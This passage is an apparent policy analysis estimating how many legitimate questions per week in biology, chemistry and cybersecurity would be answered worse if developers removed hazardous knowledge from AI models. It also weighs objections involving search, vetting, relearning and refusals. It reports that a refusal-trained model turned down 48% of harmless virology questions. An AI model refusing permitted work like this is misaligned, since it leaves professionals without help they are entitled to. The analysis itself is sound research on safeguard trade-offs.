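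The experiments without web search therefore suggest that a model loses between a third and nine-tenths of its knowledge in a removal category. Search and pasted documents can make up for part of this loss. A reasonable middle value of d is 40%, which corresponds to a loss of 80% with half of it recovered. The low value of 10% corresponds to a lenient filter and good search, and the high value of 90% to thorough removal and no search. All three values assume that the assistant could have answered nearly all of the questions before removal.

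### The completed estimate

The table gives low, middle and high values for each factor. "Measured" means a survey covered roughly the right group, "inferred" means a calculation from related data, and "assumed" means a guess. The label "measured" applies only to the middle value, and the low and high values allow for bias in the surveys or differences between them.

| Factor | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
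|---|---|---|---|
| N, people employed | 2.5 / 3.6 / 5.2 million (inferred) | 2.0 / 3.3 / 6.6 million (inferred) | 3 / 5 / 10 million (inferred) |
| t, share whose work touches hazardous topics | 0.5 / 5 / 10% (inferred) | 1 / 3 / 10% (assumed) | 10 / 15 / 22% (measured) |
| u, share of those who use AI assistants weekly | 35 / 50 / 75% (measured) | 15 / 40 / 75% (assumed) | 40 / 60 / 80% (inferred) |
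| q, questions per user per week | 7 / 20 / 50 (inferred) | 7 / 20 / 50 (inferred) | 7 / 20 / 50 (inferred) |
| h, share of questions in a removal category | 1 / 5 / 20% (assumed) | 1 / 5 / 20% (assumed) | 2 / 10 / 40% (assumed) |
| d, share answered materially worse | 10 / 40 / 90% (inferred) | 10 / 40 / 90% (inferred) | 10 / 40 / 90% (inferred) |

Biology covers life scientists and their technicians. Chemistry covers chemists, chemical engineers, chemical technicians, and health and safety specialists. For cybersecurity, t is the share of staff in attack-related jobs. The values of h are twice as high for cybersecurity because a broad removal of attack techniques would cover much of the daily work of people in those jobs, whereas a virologist may use an assistant mostly for editing and data analysis.

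For biology, the middle values give

3,600,000 × 5% × 50% × 20 × 5% × 40% = 36,000 affected questions per week.

Of the 180,000 people whose work touches hazardous topics, 90,000 use an assistant weekly. These users each ask an average of 0.4 affected questions a week, or one every two and a half weeks.

Multiplying all the low values or all the high values gives an extremely wide range. A more plausible range again assumes that the errors are independent. Let r be the ratio between the middle value of a factor and its low or high value, always written as a number above 1. The combined error is then

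exp(√(sum of (ln r)² over the six factors)).

For biology, this is a factor of about 28 downwards and 8 upwards. The table calls the result the plausible range.

| Affected questions per week | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors low | 30 | 20 | 1,700 |
| Plausible low | 1,300 | 900 | 30,000 |
| Middle | 36,000 | 16,000 | 360,000 |
| Plausible high | 280,000 | 170,000 | 2.7 million |
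| All factors high | 3.5 million | 4.5 million | 32 million |

The middle estimate for cybersecurity is ten times the one for biology because cybersecurity has more people, a higher assumed h and slightly more common weekly use of assistants. About 750,000 people have attack-related jobs, roughly four times the 180,000 counted in biology, and the assumed h is twice as high. With the same h in both fields, cybersecurity would still have five times as many affected questions.

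All these figures assume that every assistant lacks the knowledge. Removing only biological knowledge would not affect questions in the other two columns, and one developer's removal would not affect users of other developers' models. If only ChatGPT lacked the biological knowledge, and 71% of these users relied on it, as in Elsevier's survey of researchers, the middle estimate would fall from 36,000 to about 26,000.

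### Which factor matters most

The next table changes one factor at a time for biology and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Factor | Result with the low value | Result with the high value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, share in a removal category | 7,200 | 144,000 | 20 |
| t, share whose work touches hazardous topics | 3,600 | 72,000 | 20 |
| d, share answered materially worse | 9,000 | 81,000 | 9 |
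| q, questions per user per week | 12,600 | 90,000 | 7 |
| u, share who use assistants weekly | 25,200 | 54,000 | 2.1 |
| N, people employed | 25,000 | 52,000 | 2.1 |

The result depends most on h in chemistry and cybersecurity, and equally on h and t in biology. Only h is based on a guess in all three fields. If N were known exactly, the plausible range for biology would still be about 1,300 to 270,000, but if h were known to equal its middle value, the range would narrow to about 1,900 to 160,000.

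A developer partly controls h by choosing which categories to remove. Narrow categories would keep h low, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. In a *Beyond Data Filtering* experiment that removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, the strict filter also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A filter that broad would raise h for many people who never work with pathogens.

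### A misleading comparison of two groups

Headline figures suggest a far larger contrast between cybersecurity and biology than the formula does. Multiplying ISC2's 5.5 million security workers by its 28% adoption rate gives about 1.5 million people. Multiplying the 8,902 people on the US select-agent register by the 58% adoption rate from Elsevier's researcher survey gives about 5,200. The cybersecurity group therefore appears to be about 300 times as large.

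Much of this contrast comes from mismatched definitions. ISC2's workforce figure covers 18 countries, while the register covers only the United States. The 28% is the share of teams that have integrated AI security tools, and the 58% is the share of individuals who have ever used AI for work. Neither rate measures weekly use of an AI assistant. The groups also differ in how specialised they are. Much security work requires no knowledge of attacks, whereas everyone on the register has clearance for dangerous agents.

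A closer match would compare Americans in attack-related jobs with Americans on the register, using weekly rates of assistant use for both. ISC2 counted about 1.3 million American security workers. If 12% of them do attack-related work and 60% of those use an assistant weekly, there are about 94,000 such users. If 50% of the people on the register use one weekly, there are about 4,500. The ratio of security users to register users then falls from 300 to 21. It would fall further if the biological group included people who need to know about dangerous pathogens but don't handle them.

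### Why averages mislead

Suppose a workforce has 10,000 people, and each asks an assistant 20 questions a week. One in ten is a specialist, with 20% of her questions in a removal category. For everyone else, the share is 0.1%. The average is

10% × 20% + 90% × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%.

Specialists ask 96% of the questions in this category. Each specialist asks four a week, while the other nine in ten people in the workforce ask about one a year, so this average describes neither group. A survey that reached few specialists would therefore find almost no problem.

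Specialists may also ask more questions than their colleagues. If they ask three times as many, the average becomes

(10% × 3 × 20% + 90% × 0.1%) ÷ (10% × 3 + 90%) ≈ 5.1%.

The workforce now asks 240,000 questions a week, of which about 12,200 are in the category. An analyst who still used the first average, 2.1%, would expect only about 5,000. Avoiding this error requires usage records that include both q and h for the same group of people, preferably with separate figures for specialists.

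Non-specialists could also add many affected questions if there are enough of them. The estimate for biology counts only the 5% of the workforce whose work touches hazardous topics. If 0.1% of questions from the other 95% also fall in a removal category, they add about 14,000 affected questions a week to the specialists' 36,000. At 0.3%, they would add more than 36,000. A filter that discards ordinary laboratory protocols could easily have this effect, because non-specialists also ask about cell cultures and DNA copying.

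### Objections to reasoning from these counts

Counting affected questions gives each one equal weight. A poor answer about the history of a toxin may delay a chemist by a few minutes, but a confident wrong answer about treating someone exposed to it could lead to that person's death. If one in a thousand of the 36,000 biology questions affected each week were urgent, those 36 could matter more than all the rest. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing what to remove. Li and colleagues included mainly offensive knowledge in their benchmark and tried to leave out defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures. The loss in virology shows that removal does not always stay within such a boundary. Weighing the importance of questions still requires a count, but it should be broken down by type of question.

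Looking things up can't always replace what a model remembers. A microbiologist with a failing cell culture doesn't know which paper explains it, so the model has to suggest possible causes before anyone can search for them. The best evidence that lookup is enough is that filtered models succeeded when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. However, O'Brien and colleagues designed those 1,000 questions so that a layperson could answer them easily with the abstract.

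Search also weakens the case for removal, because if it restores knowledge for a professional, it may do the same for someone with harmful intentions. O'Brien and colleagues respond that an assistant adds little for such a person, who could search without it, but the same is true of the professional. Search therefore reduces both how much removal hinders professionals and how much it prevents misuse. Which effect shrinks more depends on how much each kind of user relies on the model to find and combine sources.

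A developer could also give vetted users a fuller model, so that removal would not affect their questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant, in which everyone uses the same filtered model but only trusted users can connect it to databases of dual-use knowledge. It is less clear how easily a developer could train the knowledge back in. After training on about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. But the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still resisted relearning hazardous biology after 300 million tokens. Part of the difference may be that the first test measured text prediction and the second measured question answering.

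How much vetting reduces the count depends on whom it reaches. Giving the full model to everyone on the US select-agent register would cover only 5% of the 180,000 people in the middle estimate for biology. The share of questions covered could be higher, because people who often need the knowledge have the most reason to apply. But someone who needs it once a year is unlikely to apply in advance, and may not know that the standard model lacks it. Vetting also can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download.

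A further objection is that assistants already refuse many of these questions, so removal would take away less than the estimate implies. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous questions in the ordinary way, it also refused 48% of harmless virology questions and answered only 22% correctly. The RMU model refused none of the virology questions and answered 25% correctly. So for users of a model that refuses this often, switching to unlearning would hardly change the share of correct answers, but would raise the share of wrong ones from 30% to 75%.

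Refusals also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A penetration tester whose assistant keeps refusing may stop asking about attacks, and his questions then no longer appear in usage records. The q and h that companies observe today would therefore be lower than with a more helpful assistant. The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer choosing between blocking and removal should compare the two directly, while one choosing between removal and no safeguard should count the questions people would ask if nothing stopped them.

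Finally, even a very large number of affected questions does not show that removal does more harm than good. An example with invented costs shows why. The middle estimate for biology amounts to about 1.9 million affected questions a year. If each wasted $20 worth of working time, the annual cost would be about $37 million. If a biological catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, removal would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual probability of one by at least

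$37 million ÷ $1 trillion ≈ 1 in 27,000.

With the plausible high estimate of 280,000 questions a week, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 3,400. The count helps set this threshold, but it doesn't measure whether removal would lower the risk by that much. That depends on how much an assistant helps an attacker and whether the attacker could use another model. Removal could also raise the risk if it slowed work on vaccines or detecting outbreaks.

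This balance may differ between fields. Li and colleagues thought that developers could remove some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, with little harm to defensive work. They were more cautious about cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. The estimate is another reason for caution there, because cybersecurity has by far the most affected questions and many of them would come from people trying to stop attacks.
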